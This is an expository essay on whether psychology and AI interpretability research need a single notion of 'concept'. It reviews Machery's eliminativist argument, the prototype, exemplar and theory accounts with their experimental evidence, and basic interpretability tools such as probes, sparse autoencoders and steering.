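# Concept pluralism and eliminativism, and whether interpretability needs a single definition of "concept"

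## What psychologists and interpretability researchers call a concept

In psychology, a concept is roughly the knowledge a person uses to sort, reason about or talk about some kind of thing. Decades of experiments suggest that people store this knowledge in several quite different forms. Concept eliminativists argue that these forms have too little in common to share a scientific name, so psychologists should drop the word "concept" and name each form separately. Concept pluralists accept the variety but keep the word. Other theorists hold that concepts are all one kind of thing.

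A similar question has come up in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what trained neural networks compute internally. Interpretability researchers use the word "concept" for labels that people have chosen, groups of similar examples, directions in a space of numbers, and entries in a dictionary that a machine has learned. Whether the field needs one definition for all of these, or several notions with separate names, depends partly on facts about networks and partly on the purpose of a shared scientific term. Psychologists and philosophers debated this question earlier and in much more detail.

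### The psychologists' sense of the word

Psychologists seldom spell out what they mean by "concept". In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), the philosopher Edouard Machery characterises a concept of x as a body of information about x that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher cognition about x, such as categorising, drawing inductions, understanding words and planning. He intends this to capture psychologists' usage and also to tidy it up.

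The requirement that a concept be used in most higher cognition rules out specialised stores of knowledge. An English speaker's tacit knowledge of English syntax is used only to parse and produce sentences, so it is not a concept. Information about dogs meets the requirement because the same information helps a person classify an animal as a dog, guess what it will do next and understand the word "dog".

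Most people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man, although a day-old or arthritic cheetah cannot, because such cheetahs don't come to mind by default. The rest of what a person knows about cheetahs is background knowledge, which they can use when the default knowledge isn't enough. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found reaction-time evidence for such defaults in 1982. After reading a sentence about a skunk, people took about the same time to confirm that skunks stink whether or not the sentence had made the smell relevant. With less automatic knowledge, such as that a person can walk on a roof, they took longer when the sentence had not made it relevant.

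Barsalou later concluded from other data that people assemble a concept afresh for each occasion and keep no fixed one in memory. Machery replies that the variation is modest, since one person's typicality ratings correlate at about 0.8 from one session to the next. That correlation fits Machery's view that people have a stable default and adjust it to the situation, but it leaves open how much the adjustment matters.

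Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, distinguish concepts from categories. For example, the concept of dogs is in someone's head, while the category is the dogs themselves.

### Why definitions lost ground

For a long time, the standard view was that the information in a concept is a definition. On this view, to have the concept of a bachelor is to know that something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. Philosophers call this the classical theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) attributes much of the theory's appeal to its economy. The same few conditions explain how somebody learns the concept (by combining simpler ones), how they categorise things (by checking the conditions) and what the concept applies to (whatever meets them).

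But hardly anyone can produce the definitions. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game", for which no obvious condition covers roulette, Frisbee and professional baseball but excludes wars and leisurely walks. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" has a problem, because the definition includes the Pope. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and they have not agreed on a replacement since.

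That record might only show that definitions are hard to state, but psychologists also had evidence of a different kind. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, with ninety seconds for each. The things came from six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with twenty in each. In four categories, the lists yielded exactly one attribute that all twenty members shared, and in the other two they yielded none. In three of those four, the shared attribute also applied to many things outside the category (people eat fruit, but they also eat bread). Many attributes were shared by some members of a category but not all, a pattern Wittgenstein had called family resemblance. The more a member's attributes overlapped with those of other members, the more typical people judged it to be, with rank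 correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across the categories.

An attribute list contains what comes readily to mind, and Rosch and Mervis allowed that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining feature. They also offered an explanation for why people feel so sure that one exists. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared only two. Somebody who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars, trucks and buses will naturally assume that vehicles in general have a lot in common.

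Categories also turned out to have unclear boundaries. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked them in two sessions whether the first item belonged to the second. The students agreed with each other about clear members and clear non-members, and their answers stayed the same across sessions. They disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their own answers in the second session.

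None of this refutes the classical theory outright, since people might carry different definitions or apply one carelessly. But the theory doesn't explain why people are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is, and psychologists moved to theories that do. Some models still use rules. Goldstone and colleagues describe models in which a learner forms a simple rule and memorises its exceptions.

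### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

A prototype is stored statistical information about the properties that are typical of a category or that help distinguish its members from other things. A bird prototype would include the information that birds usually fly, lay eggs and have beaks. To categorise an animal, a person compares it with the prototypes of the candidate categories and picks the closest. Machery notes that prototype theorists usually treat this comparison as linear, meaning that each matching property adds its own amount to the similarity score, regardless of which other properties match. A robin matches the bird prototype better than a penguin does, and people do judge penguins to be atypical birds.

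In a 1968 experiment, Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people to sort patterns of dots. They had made each pattern by slightly shifting the dots of an original, or prototype, at random. Afterwards people sorted the prototype, which they had never seen, better than new distortions of it. Posner and Keele concluded that people had extracted the prototype from the patterns they trained on.

An exemplar is stored information about one particular member of a category, such as Fido or last month's visit to the dentist. On the exemplar account, a concept of dogs is a set of remembered dogs rather than an average, and a new animal counts as a dog if it resembles them closely enough. Theorists usually make the comparison nonlinear, so that one very close match outweighs several mediocre ones. Doctors seem to work this way at least some of the time. In research that Goldstone and colleagues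 review, doctors diagnosed skin disorders better when a case resembled one they had already seen, even when the resemblance lay in features they knew to be irrelevant. Exemplar models can also explain the 1968 dot-pattern result, because the unseen original lies close to all the distortions made from it, so that result does not decide between the two accounts.

In this debate, a theory is stored causal, functional or law-like knowledge about a category. Even a child's hunch that an animal's insides make it what it is would count. Categorising with a theory means finding the category that best explains what one sees. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin give the example of a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. Onlookers conclude that he is drunk. They can hardly have reached that conclusion by comparing him with the typical features of drunk people, which are unlikely to include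 jumping into pools fully dressed. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about an animal that looked exactly like a raccoon but had a skunk's internal organs, skunk parents and skunk offspring. Older children were more likely to call it a skunk.

Goldstone and colleagues point out that the evidence in this literature depends on which categories experimenters choose. Evidence for prototypes tends to come from categories built around a single pattern, evidence for exemplars from categories with exceptions that people have to memorise, and evidence for theories from material that people already know something about. A fairer comparison tests the rival models on the same categories, in a case where they make opposite predictions.

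### A case where prototypes and exemplars disagree

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, designed a set of categories for this purpose. They showed people cards printed with geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each of these dimensions had two possible values, so four digits describe a card. If 1 stands for red, triangle, large and two shapes, then 1110 is a single large red triangle and 1010 is a single large red circle. Participants learned by trial and error to sort nine cards into two categories:

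- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

On each dimension, most members of A have the value 1, so A's prototype is 1111. The card 1110 differs from the prototype in one place and 1010 in two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier to learn than 1010. Weighting the dimensions unequally cannot reverse this prediction, because the two cards differ only on the second dimension, where 1110 has the value more common in A. If that dimension has no weight, the model predicts that the cards are equally easy to learn.

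Medin and Schaffer's own model stores only exemplars. To compare two cards, it starts from 1 and multiplies by some fraction for every dimension on which they differ. Their intuition for multiplying was the shop mannequin, which resembles a human being in a great many ways, yet a single difference (it is not alive) is enough to cancel them all. The probability of answering "A" is then the card's summed similarity to the stored A cards, divided by its summed similarity to all nine:

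P(A) = (sum of similarities to A cards) / (sum of similarities to A cards + sum of similarities to B cards)

The model allows a different fraction for each dimension. If the fraction is 0.3 for all of them, one mismatch gives a similarity of 0.3, two give 0.09, three give 0.027 and four give 0.0081.

| Stored card | Category | Mismatches with 1110 | Similarity to 1110 | Mismatches with 1010 | Similarity to 1010 |
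|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1010 | A | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1101 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0111 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 1100 | B | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0110 | B | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0001 | B | 4 | 0.0081 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0000 | B | 3 | 0.027 | 2 | 0.09 |

For 1110 the A column adds up to 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.57, and the B column to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.0081 + 0.027 = 0.6351. So P(A) = 1.57 / 2.2051, or about 0.71.

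For 1010 the sums are 0.3 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.027 + 0.027 = 1.654 and 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.027 + 0.09 = 0.297. So P(A) = 1.654 / 1.951, or about 0.85.

The exemplar model therefore makes 1010 the easier card. Two of the cards that differ from 1110 in only one place, 1100 and 0110, are in category B, so 1110's similarity to them counts toward the wrong category. Both of the cards that differ from 1010 in only one place are in A. The model does not use closeness to the average of A. If the same fraction is used on every dimension, 1010 remains easier for any value up to roughly 0.83, not just 0.3.

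Medin and Schaffer's 32 participants made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 while learning and 3.3 on 1010, a statistically significant difference in the direction the exemplar model predicts. Their ratings in the test that followed differed in the same direction, but not significantly. When the experiment was repeated with schematic faces, the difference in errors across all participants was small and unreliable. The difference was reliable among the 14 who mastered the task, and all 14 responded faster to the face coded 1010 than to the one coded 1110.

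The result may be a limited guide to ordinary concepts. In the first of these two experiments, a model that simply adds up evidence from the separate dimensions, with some extra credit for cards seen in training, fitted the final classifications about as well as the exemplar model (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.81). The exemplar model's advantage was mainly in fitting the learning errors, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.99. Nine cards, each shown up to sixteen times, are also unusually easy to memorise one by one. Still, the example shows that "people store a prototype" and "people store exemplars" are distinct hypotheses with different consequences, even when both rest on similarity. Goldstone and colleagues cite a count of at least thirty studies that have used the same nine-item structure.

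### The psychologist's question and the philosopher's

All of this work tries to explain how people categorise and draw inferences. Philosophers usually ask a different question about concepts. On Machery's account, they want to know what allows a person to have any thoughts about a thing at all, such as beliefs, hopes or doubts about triangles. Prototype theorists don't address this question. They can hold that people use a prototype to categorise dogs without claiming that a person needs the prototype to have any beliefs about dogs.

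The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science frames the philosopher's question slightly differently, as one about what a concept refers to in the world and why. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the muscles is wrong, because it is a disease of the joints, but their belief is still about arthritis. The information in their head therefore does not settle by itself what the belief is about, and most theories of reference appeal to some further relation between the thinker and the world. Under the classical theory, the psychologist's question and the philosopher's looked like one, because a definition could both guide categorisation and fix reference, but they became separate questions once psychologists gave up on definitions.

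The encyclopedia entry uses "concept" for the mental representation that refers, and "conceptions" for the stored information associated with it. Machery uses "concept" for the stored information. This difference in usage causes real problems. When the philosopher Jerry Fodor reviewed a long psychological survey of concepts, he declared that nearly all current cognitive science on the subject was wrong. Machery thinks many such quarrels are empty because the two sides are theorising about different things. His own argument, like the dispute over prototypes, exemplars and theories, concerns the psychologist's question.

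### What interpretability researchers work with

Interpretability has its own vocabulary, which an example can introduce. Suppose engineers have trained a neural network to name bird species, and someone gives it a photograph of an American robin, which has a reddish breast.

The network receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The list that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's **activation**. The activation here has 768 numbers, so it is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Pictures that the network treats alike tend to have activations near each other. Activations change from picture to picture, but the network's weights stay the same. These are the numbers that training has fixed and that determine how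 each layer turns its input into its output.

A **direction** is a vector in this space along which researchers assume some property varies. One simple way to find a "red breast" direction is to average the activations for many pictures of red-breasted birds and subtract the average for other birds. The inner product of the robin's activation with this vector is that layer's score for how red-breasted the bird is.

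A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant, and predicts "red breast" when the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and b on pictures with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. Because w is a vector in activation space, it also gives a direction there. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to name the species.

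With both recipes the researcher has to decide on "red breast" beforehand. A **sparse autoencoder** needs no such decision. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ is the amount of it present in this activation, and b is a constant. There may be many thousands of elements, and training pushes almost all of the amounts to zero for any one picture while keeping the sum close to the original activation. The robin might activate a few dozen elements. To find out what an element stands for, a researcher looks at the pictures that activate it most strongly. If they all show reddish breasts, "red breast" is a reasonable name. Researchers name the elements only after training, and some have no obvious name.

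In a **concept bottleneck model**, people choose and name the concepts before training. To identify a bird, the network first predicts attributes such as breast colour, beak shape and wing pattern, then uses those predictions to identify the species. If it wrongly predicts that a robin's breast is grey, a user can correct that value and see whether the predicted species changes.

**Steering** means changing what a model does by altering its activations, usually by adding a direction to them. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding the "red breast" direction while the network processes a picture of a plain brown thrush might shift its answer towards "robin". If it does, this shows that changing the activation along that direction affects the output, which a successful probe does not show.

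Interpretability researchers use "concept" to mean an attribute in a bottleneck model, a direction in activation space, a dictionary element, or a cluster of similar examples.

### Natural kinds

Scientists often discover that one word refers to several things, or that several words refer to one. The usual standard in the debate over concepts is the natural kind, which Machery defines as a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of one or more common causal mechanisms. Water is a natural kind because samples of it behave alike in many ways as a result of consisting of the same molecules. The class of things somebody would carry out of a burning house is not a natural kind, because it may include both children and jewellery, and little else follows from their belonging to it.

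The properties that count are ones that scientists have to discover. The feature used to pick out a class does not count, since every class has one, including the contents of the burning house. Natural kinds matter to a science because they let scientists generalise from one member to others, as a chemist does from one sample of water to the next. When scientists find that their categories do not match the kinds in their field, they sometimes redraw the categories, as chemists did in the eighteenth century, and sometimes drop a term altogether. Machery thinks "concept" is probably a term to drop.

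## Machery's case for dropping the word "concept"

In *Concepts are Not a Natural Kind* (2004, published in a journal in 2005), Machery argued that "concept" is a poor term for making scientific generalisations about the mind. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he went further and urged psychologists to eliminate the term and replace it with better ones. He is slightly more cautious in the 2010 précis, where he says that psychologists will "probably" have to abandon it.

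Put together from these works, the argument runs like this:

1. A concept of x is a body of information about x that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher cognition about x.
2. People do have such default bodies of information.
3. For most things they think about, people have several of them, typically a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. Each is a concept in its own right and not a part of a larger one.
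4. Prototypes, exemplars and theories have few scientifically important properties in common.
5. So concepts are not a natural kind.
6. If a theoretical term fails to pick out a natural kind, scientists should drop it unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
7. The benefits of keeping "concept" do not clearly outweigh the costs.
8. So psychologists should drop "concept" and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories.

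Machery calls the combination of steps 3 and 4 the heterogeneity hypothesis. Nobody disputes that a person can know what dogs are typically like, remember a particular dog called Fido, and have some idea why puppies resemble their parents. According to the hypothesis, people retrieve each of these bodies of information by default and often use them in different processes, so they have more than one way of deciding whether something is a dog. Each body of information is also a concept. A psychologist could agree that memory contains prototypes, exemplars and theories but hold that only the prototypes are concepts. Few of Machery's commentators objected to the hypothesis, and he worries that this is because they confused the claim that memory contains all three with the claim that all three are concepts.

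### Whether people have default knowledge

The first step only settles how to use the word. The second is an empirical claim, and findings that typicality shifts with context seem to count against it. The psychologists Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben had people read about a woman who volunteers to milk "the animal" on visits to a farm, and they judged cows and goats to be typical animals. When the sentence was about a girl begging to ride the animal, they judged horses and mules to be typical instead. Barsalou found that people rate the typicality of birds differently when they take the point of view of someone from China. He also found that the same individuals get different typicality ratings when experimenters present them as computer programmers instead of teachers. Ratings from different participants correlate at only about 0.5.

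Machery answers that most of these results have no bearing on the default assumption. People who have just read about milking are rating animals as members of the category of milked animals, which is different from the category of animals. People asked to rate birds as someone else would have to set their own concept aside. Teachers and programmers are different categories too, even when they contain the same individuals. Differences between people do not show whether one person retrieves the same information each time.

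Machery still takes the 0.8 correlation between one person's ratings in two sessions as the relevant figure. The correlation is higher when the sessions are only an hour or a day apart, and the ratings of the most and least typical items change little. Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, so one session's ratings account for roughly two-thirds of the variance in the next. Machery attributes the rest to people adjusting the default to the situation. This is plausible, but it makes the assumption hard to refute, because only very large variability would count against it and he does not say how large.

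Brain imaging gives some independent support. Jill Weisberg and colleagues trained people to use unfamiliar tools, then scanned them while they matched pictures of the tools. The task requires only information about shape, but areas that store information about how tools move also became active. Machery takes this as a sign that people retrieve some information automatically, whether or not they need it, although he notes that the study was not designed to test this. He also predicts that people under time pressure will reject the sentence "A man can outrun a cheetah" because they will not have time to think of an old or three-legged cheetah. That would be a direct test, but he reports no result.

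Psychologists who give up the default assumption might still have to drop the word "concept". Linda Smith and Larissa Samuelson agree with Machery that concepts are by definition stable bodies of knowledge, but they deny that people have any, and suggest that psychologists may have to give up concepts for that reason. Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz prefer to redefine a concept as whatever information a person assembles in working memory for the task at hand. So the assumption bears more on Machery's reasons for dropping the word than on whether psychologists should drop it.

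### Prototypes and exemplars in the laboratory

Machery's main evidence for several kinds of concept is a survey of about thirty years of experiments on categorisation and induction. Psychologists had mostly treated these experiments as tests of which single theory of concepts was correct. On that assumption, Medin and Schaffer's finding that a card further from the prototype can be easier to learn counts against prototype theories. But if people have several kinds of concept, the finding shows only that they relied on exemplars in that task, and they should rely on prototypes in other tasks.

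Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, looked for such tasks. They suspected that the design of earlier experiments had favoured exemplars. The categories typically had about four members each and differed little from each other. Researchers also tended to compare the models only at the end of training, after participants had plenty of time to memorise every item.

In Smith and Minda's first experiment, 32 students learned to sort fourteen nonsense words into two groups of seven. Each group was built around a prototype, such as "gafuzi" for one and "wysero" for the other. Smith and Minda made the remaining words by swapping in letters from the opposite prototype, so that "gafuzi" became "gafuzo", for example. In one version of the task, every word shared at least four of its six letters with its own prototype. In the other, each group contained one exception that shared five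 letters with the wrong prototype. The students went through the set 28 times, or 392 trials, and heard a sound after each answer that signaled whether they were right. Smith and Minda then fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers at successive stages of learning. They didn't average across students first because averaging puts the prototype model at a disadvantage.

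Across the paper's four experiments, the better model depended on the categories and the stage of learning. The prototype model had a strong early advantage that faded slowly when the categories were larger and easier to tell apart, but the exemplar model was better even at the start when they were smaller and harder to tell apart. Smith and Minda suggested that people often begin with prototypes and come to rely on memorised exemplars later.

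This looks like just what Machery needs, but Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz, in a commentary on the précis, objected that he had left out the debate that followed. Nosofsky and Zaki had pointed out in 2002 that Smith and Minda tested a restricted exemplar model. Apart from an allowance for guessing, that model turns similarities into answers by the same formula as Medin and Schaffer's. Individual people often answer more decisively than the formula predicts. A less restricted model adds an exponent:

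P(A) = a^γ / (a^γ + b^γ)

Here a and b are the item's summed similarities to the two categories, and γ measures how consistently the person chooses the more similar category. When γ is 1, this is the original formula. In the earlier example, the card 1110 had summed similarities of 1.57 and 0.6351, so P(A) was about 0.71. With γ = 3, P(A) is about 0.94. When Nosofsky and Zaki let γ vary, the exemplar model consistently fitted better than the prototype model.

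Machery's other evidence for prototypes has a similar problem. In dot-pattern studies, participants saw strong distortions of a single prototype pattern and then judged whether new patterns belonged with them. They accepted the unseen prototype most often, followed by slight distortions, strong distortions and random patterns. Exemplar and prototype models both predict this order, but Smith and Minda reported that only the prototype model could explain how steeply acceptance fell from one type to the next. Zaki and Nosofsky (2007) then showed that participants learn a good deal during the test. The steep decline may therefore come partly from the test items, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a prototype formed in training.

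Tasks in which two bodies of information conflict provide better evidence. In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks taught people an explicit rule for classifying drawings of invented animals, and let them practise. The participants then saw new animals, some of which closely resembled a practised animal from the other category. They were slower and made more mistakes on these animals, even though they knew the rule and it gave the right answer. Machery argues that the heterogeneity hypothesis predicts such conflicts and that theories with a single kind of concept do not. He also uses this point to answer a more general complaint from Zaki and Cruz, who think that a theory with three kinds of concept can accommodate almost any result. He says that a more complex theory often has testable consequences that a simpler one lacks.

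But Allen and Brooks's participants had a rule, not a prototype, alongside their set of exemplars. Machery doubts that people have such rules for natural categories outside the laboratory. The experiment is good evidence that two bodies of information about one category can compete, but weaker evidence that prototypes and exemplars do. Research on doctors is closer to everyday expertise. According to a review that Machery cites, medical students learn causal theories of disease before they see any patients, later acquire memories of cases and form prototypes, and keep these bodies of knowledge largely independent.

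### Theories and time pressure

Theories seem to differ more clearly from the other two kinds. Some of the evidence concerns induction, in which people judge how likely one category is to have a property given that another has it. People are more likely to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they hear that robins have it than if they hear that penguins do. Models based on prototypes or exemplars explain this well, since robins resemble other birds more than penguins do.

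Julia Proffitt and colleagues gave problems of this kind about trees to landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance staff. Typicality did not predict these experts' answers well. The pattern of their answers and the reasons they gave suggested that they were often thinking about possible causal mechanisms. The amount of expertise matters, so the study does not show that most people have a comparable theory of trees.

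In 1989, Lance Rips reported another case in which categorisation departed from similarity. He asked people about a round object between an American quarter and a pizza in size. They tended to say that it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. Presumably they knew that quarters are all made the same size, while a pizza can be made smaller than usual. If people categorised only by similarity, the two judgments should have agreed.

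In another commentary, the philosopher Thomas Blanchard pointed out that Rips had not asked participants to answer quickly. Neither had Keil when he asked people what kind of animal something was after an unusual transformation, but prototype researchers often set a time limit. Participants who have time to think may draw on background knowledge, which Machery's definition excludes from concepts. A 1994 study by Edward Smith and Steven Sloman gives this objection some support, because they told people to answer Rips's questions quickly and did not get his result.

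Machery replied that speed is only a symptom of default retrieval. The essential feature, he argued, is that people retrieve the information in every context, and an experiment without time pressure can still reveal such information. This defends the use of untimed experiments in general, but it does not address Smith and Sloman's result. Telling people to hurry changes the context, so if they use what they know about coins and pizzas only when they have time, they retrieve that knowledge neither quickly nor in every context.

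Blanchard accepts that one study found people using causal knowledge under time pressure. Christian Luhmann and colleagues taught people how the features of invented animals cause one another, and the participants used this knowledge to classify new animals even when they had to answer as fast as possible. But they may have learned to give more weight to causally important features, and then compared features in the usual way. Luhmann's group favoured this explanation. If it is right, people had causal knowledge available by default but no separate, theory-based way of categorising.

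Machery's answer to this relies on induction. People infer more readily from cause to effect than from effect to cause. For instance, they might be quite confident that a substance found in gazelles is also found in the lions that eat them, but less confident of the reverse. The similarity between lions and gazelles does not easily explain this difference, so some process probably uses causal knowledge and does not work by similarity. Machery still needs a case where people retrieve causal knowledge by default and use that same knowledge in such a process. Rips's participants and the tree experts seem to reason in a distinctive way, but they may be using background knowledge. Luhmann's participants retrieved causal knowledge quickly, but they may have been comparing features.

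### When information belongs to two concepts

Even if people have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory of dogs, these could all be parts of a single concept, as hybrid theories hold. Machery therefore needs a way to count concepts, and he proposes two criteria. Two pieces of information about the same thing belong to different concepts if they fail either one.

The first criterion is connection. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if retrieving and using one does not make the other easier to retrieve and use. For example, a person may believe that water is typically transparent and that water consists of H₂O molecules. If these beliefs are parts of one concept, then a person who classifies a liquid as water because it is transparent will also be in a position to conclude that it consists of H₂O. If using the first belief does not make the second easier to retrieve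 and use, the person has two concepts of water.

The second is coordination. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person regards both judgments as equally authoritative. For example, someone may believe that grandmothers have grey hair and also that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. When they meet a young-looking grandmother, the first belief would lead them to judge that she is not a grandmother, and the second that she is. Most people would trust the second belief and treat grey hair as a fallible rule of thumb, so both beliefs can be parts of one concept. There would be two concepts only if the person continued to regard the two judgments as equally good.

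Machery's evidence on this point is mostly about coordination. In a 1994 study, the psychologist Barbara Malt asked participants how much H₂O various liquids contain. Their estimates did not neatly separate the liquids people call water from the ones they don't. For example, they estimated that tea contains more H₂O than some dirtier liquids that people still call water. Whether people call a liquid water also depended on where it comes from, what it is used for and how it looks. Machery concludes that people have at least two concepts of water. One is a theory on which water is whatever consists of H₂O, and the other is a prototype that covers whatever shares water's typical origins, uses and appearance.

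Malt's result doesn't require this conclusion, since one concept could include information about chemistry, origin and use and weigh them together. To show a failure of coordination, an experimenter has to find people who accept two conflicting verdicts. Machery and Selja Seppälä tried to do this in *Against hybrid theories of concepts*. They gave participants pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit", or the same pair about whales and fish. Between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the pair, agreed with both sentences. Machery argues that people retrieve a theory of tomatoes when they accept the first sentence and a prototype when they accept the second. Because neither judgment overrides the other, he concludes that the theory and the prototype are separate concepts.

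The words "in a sense" may explain much of the agreement, because they invite the reader to look for some sense in which the sentence is true. Machery suspects that people would agree with both sentences without those words, but he admits there is no clear evidence. Keil raised the related worry that people will also agree that someone is tall and not tall, though nobody thinks they have two concepts of tallness. Machery replies that "tall" has one meaning and people are applying two standards (John is tall next to Tom Cruise and short next to Shaquille O'Neal), whereas "vegetable" in "Tomatoes are vegetables" has two meanings.

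That reply creates a difficulty for Machery, because if "vegetable" or "fruit" has one meaning in botany and another in cooking, the participants may have a single concept of tomatoes and be answering two different questions about them. Botanists and cooks also count different things as fruits, so the two meanings would not be two concepts of the same thing. Several commentators made this point more generally, arguing that a prototype and a theory cannot refer to the same category if they sort things differently. Machery answers that a concept need not refer to everything people apply it to. Someone who mistakes a wolf for a dog is still using a concept that refers only to dogs. This shows that two concepts of the same thing could sort things differently, but not that the tomato sentences are an example. Machery and Seppälä say that their argument supports the heterogeneity hypothesis only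 "tentatively".

Other critics attacked the criterion itself. *Two uneliminated uses for concepts* (2010), by Chad Gonnerman and Jonathan Weinberg, argues that it is too strong by Machery's own standards. Memories of different dogs can lead to conflicting judgments about a new animal, so a set of exemplars might fail the coordination test and break up into many concepts. Machery suggests that people may let the judgment backed by more exemplars override the other, but says that evidence for this is lacking. Scarantino, in *Evidence of Coordination as a Cure for Concept Eliminativism*, proposes weaker tests, including whether information in one part influences how a person acquires information in another. Machery objects that plainly distinct concepts pass this test, since what people know about animals in general affects what they learn about a new species. Two items within one prototype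 can also fail it, because learning one typical property of dogs need not affect learning another.

Scarantino's test does seem too weak, but that does not make Machery's the right one. Whether psychologists count one concept or three depends partly on which criterion they choose. Experiments can show how far the different bodies of information are connected and how people handle conflicts between them, but they cannot determine which criterion to use.

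### Why shared traits do not count

Machery accepts that prototypes, exemplars and theories are all bodies of information that people store in long-term memory and use in higher cognition. But he defines concepts by these traits, so finding them in every concept is not a discovery. Other shared properties, such as being mental states, are too general to interest psychologists.

The properties that would count are those that theories of concepts try to discover. Machery lists five: what sort of information a concept contains, what sort of process uses it, what format it has, which brain areas are involved, and how people acquire it. He thinks that prototypes, exemplars and theories differ on the first two and probably on the last. Similarity-based processes use prototypes and exemplars, though in different ways, while a process more like causal reasoning uses theories.

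Machery does report one important similarity between prototypes, exemplars and theories, which is that a single process seems to draw on all three when people combine concepts, as they do to understand an unfamiliar phrase. According to the heterogeneity hypothesis, such empirical generalisations about all three kinds are rare. Machery can accept a few of them, because he claims only that the kinds have little in common. He admits that there is no exact number at which "few" becomes "many", but compares this to black and white, which are different colours even though there is no sharp line between them.

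Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation, suggested that people use all three kinds to explain things, which would give the kinds another common property. Machery replies that sharing a function does not make things one kind. Ribosomes and transfer RNA both help cells make proteins, but biologists treat them as different kinds of thing. He takes Lombrozo's work to suggest instead that people may have several processes for explaining things, as they do for other abilities.

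### The practical test

Machery decides whether to eliminate a term by asking whether it helps a science achieve its aims, an approach he calls scientific eliminativism. Philosophers have often argued instead that nothing fits the term's definition, as Paul Churchland did when he argued that there are no such things as beliefs. Machery avoids this argument because it depends on disputed theories of how words refer. Someone can always reply that beliefs exist and that people were just wrong about what they are like. Machery's approach allows him to propose dropping "concept" without denying that people have prototypes, exemplars and theories, or even that these are concepts.

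Machery thinks there is a presumption against a theoretical term if it turns out not to pick out a natural kind. Some philosophers have proposed dropping "emotion" from psychology on the same grounds. The presumption is not decisive, so the next step is to compare what scientists would gain and lose by keeping such a term.

The main benefit of keeping "concept" is convenience. Machery uses the word constantly himself, and he grants that communication would be a little more cumbersome without it. But psychologists who need to refer to all three kinds at once could say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition". He expects that they would be less tempted to look for a unified theory if they used this phrase.

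Machery thinks this temptation is the main problem with the word. In the book, he blames it for useless controversies between prototype, exemplar and theory researchers, who were each trying to explain everything that concepts do. He also thinks it has drawn attention away from questions that become obvious once psychologists talk about separate kinds. When somebody sees an animal, do they use a prototype, exemplars and a theory all at once, or does the situation determine which they use? If two of these give different answers, how does the person choose? In 2010 psychologists had only scattered results on these questions. For instance, people seem more likely to use theories when they reason aloud or have expertise.

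Machery's premise that the word "concept" holds psychologists back has less support than the rest of his argument. Nina Strohminger and Bradley Moore noted in their commentary that he had given little evidence for it. Justin Couchman and colleagues, including J. David Smith of the nonsense-word experiments, went further. They said that researchers had already learned a lot about when people use which strategy, by varying the size of categories, their coherence and the stage of learning, all while calling the whole subject the study of concepts. Machery conceded that his claim is "partly speculative", but maintained that it is plausible and that psychologists would work much more on how the three kinds interact if they stopped theorising about concepts.

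Several commentators also said that the argument would eliminate too many useful terms. "Representation", "module", "algorithm" and "nutrient" probably don't name natural kinds either, yet scientists find them all useful. Machery answers that failing to name a natural kind is only half of his case. Psychologists don't try to build a general theory of representations, so "representation" doesn't mislead them, but they have spent decades on general theories of concepts. On this defence, the case against "concept" depends on psychologists' habit of seeking such theories, and much of the reason for dropping the word would disappear if they stopped.

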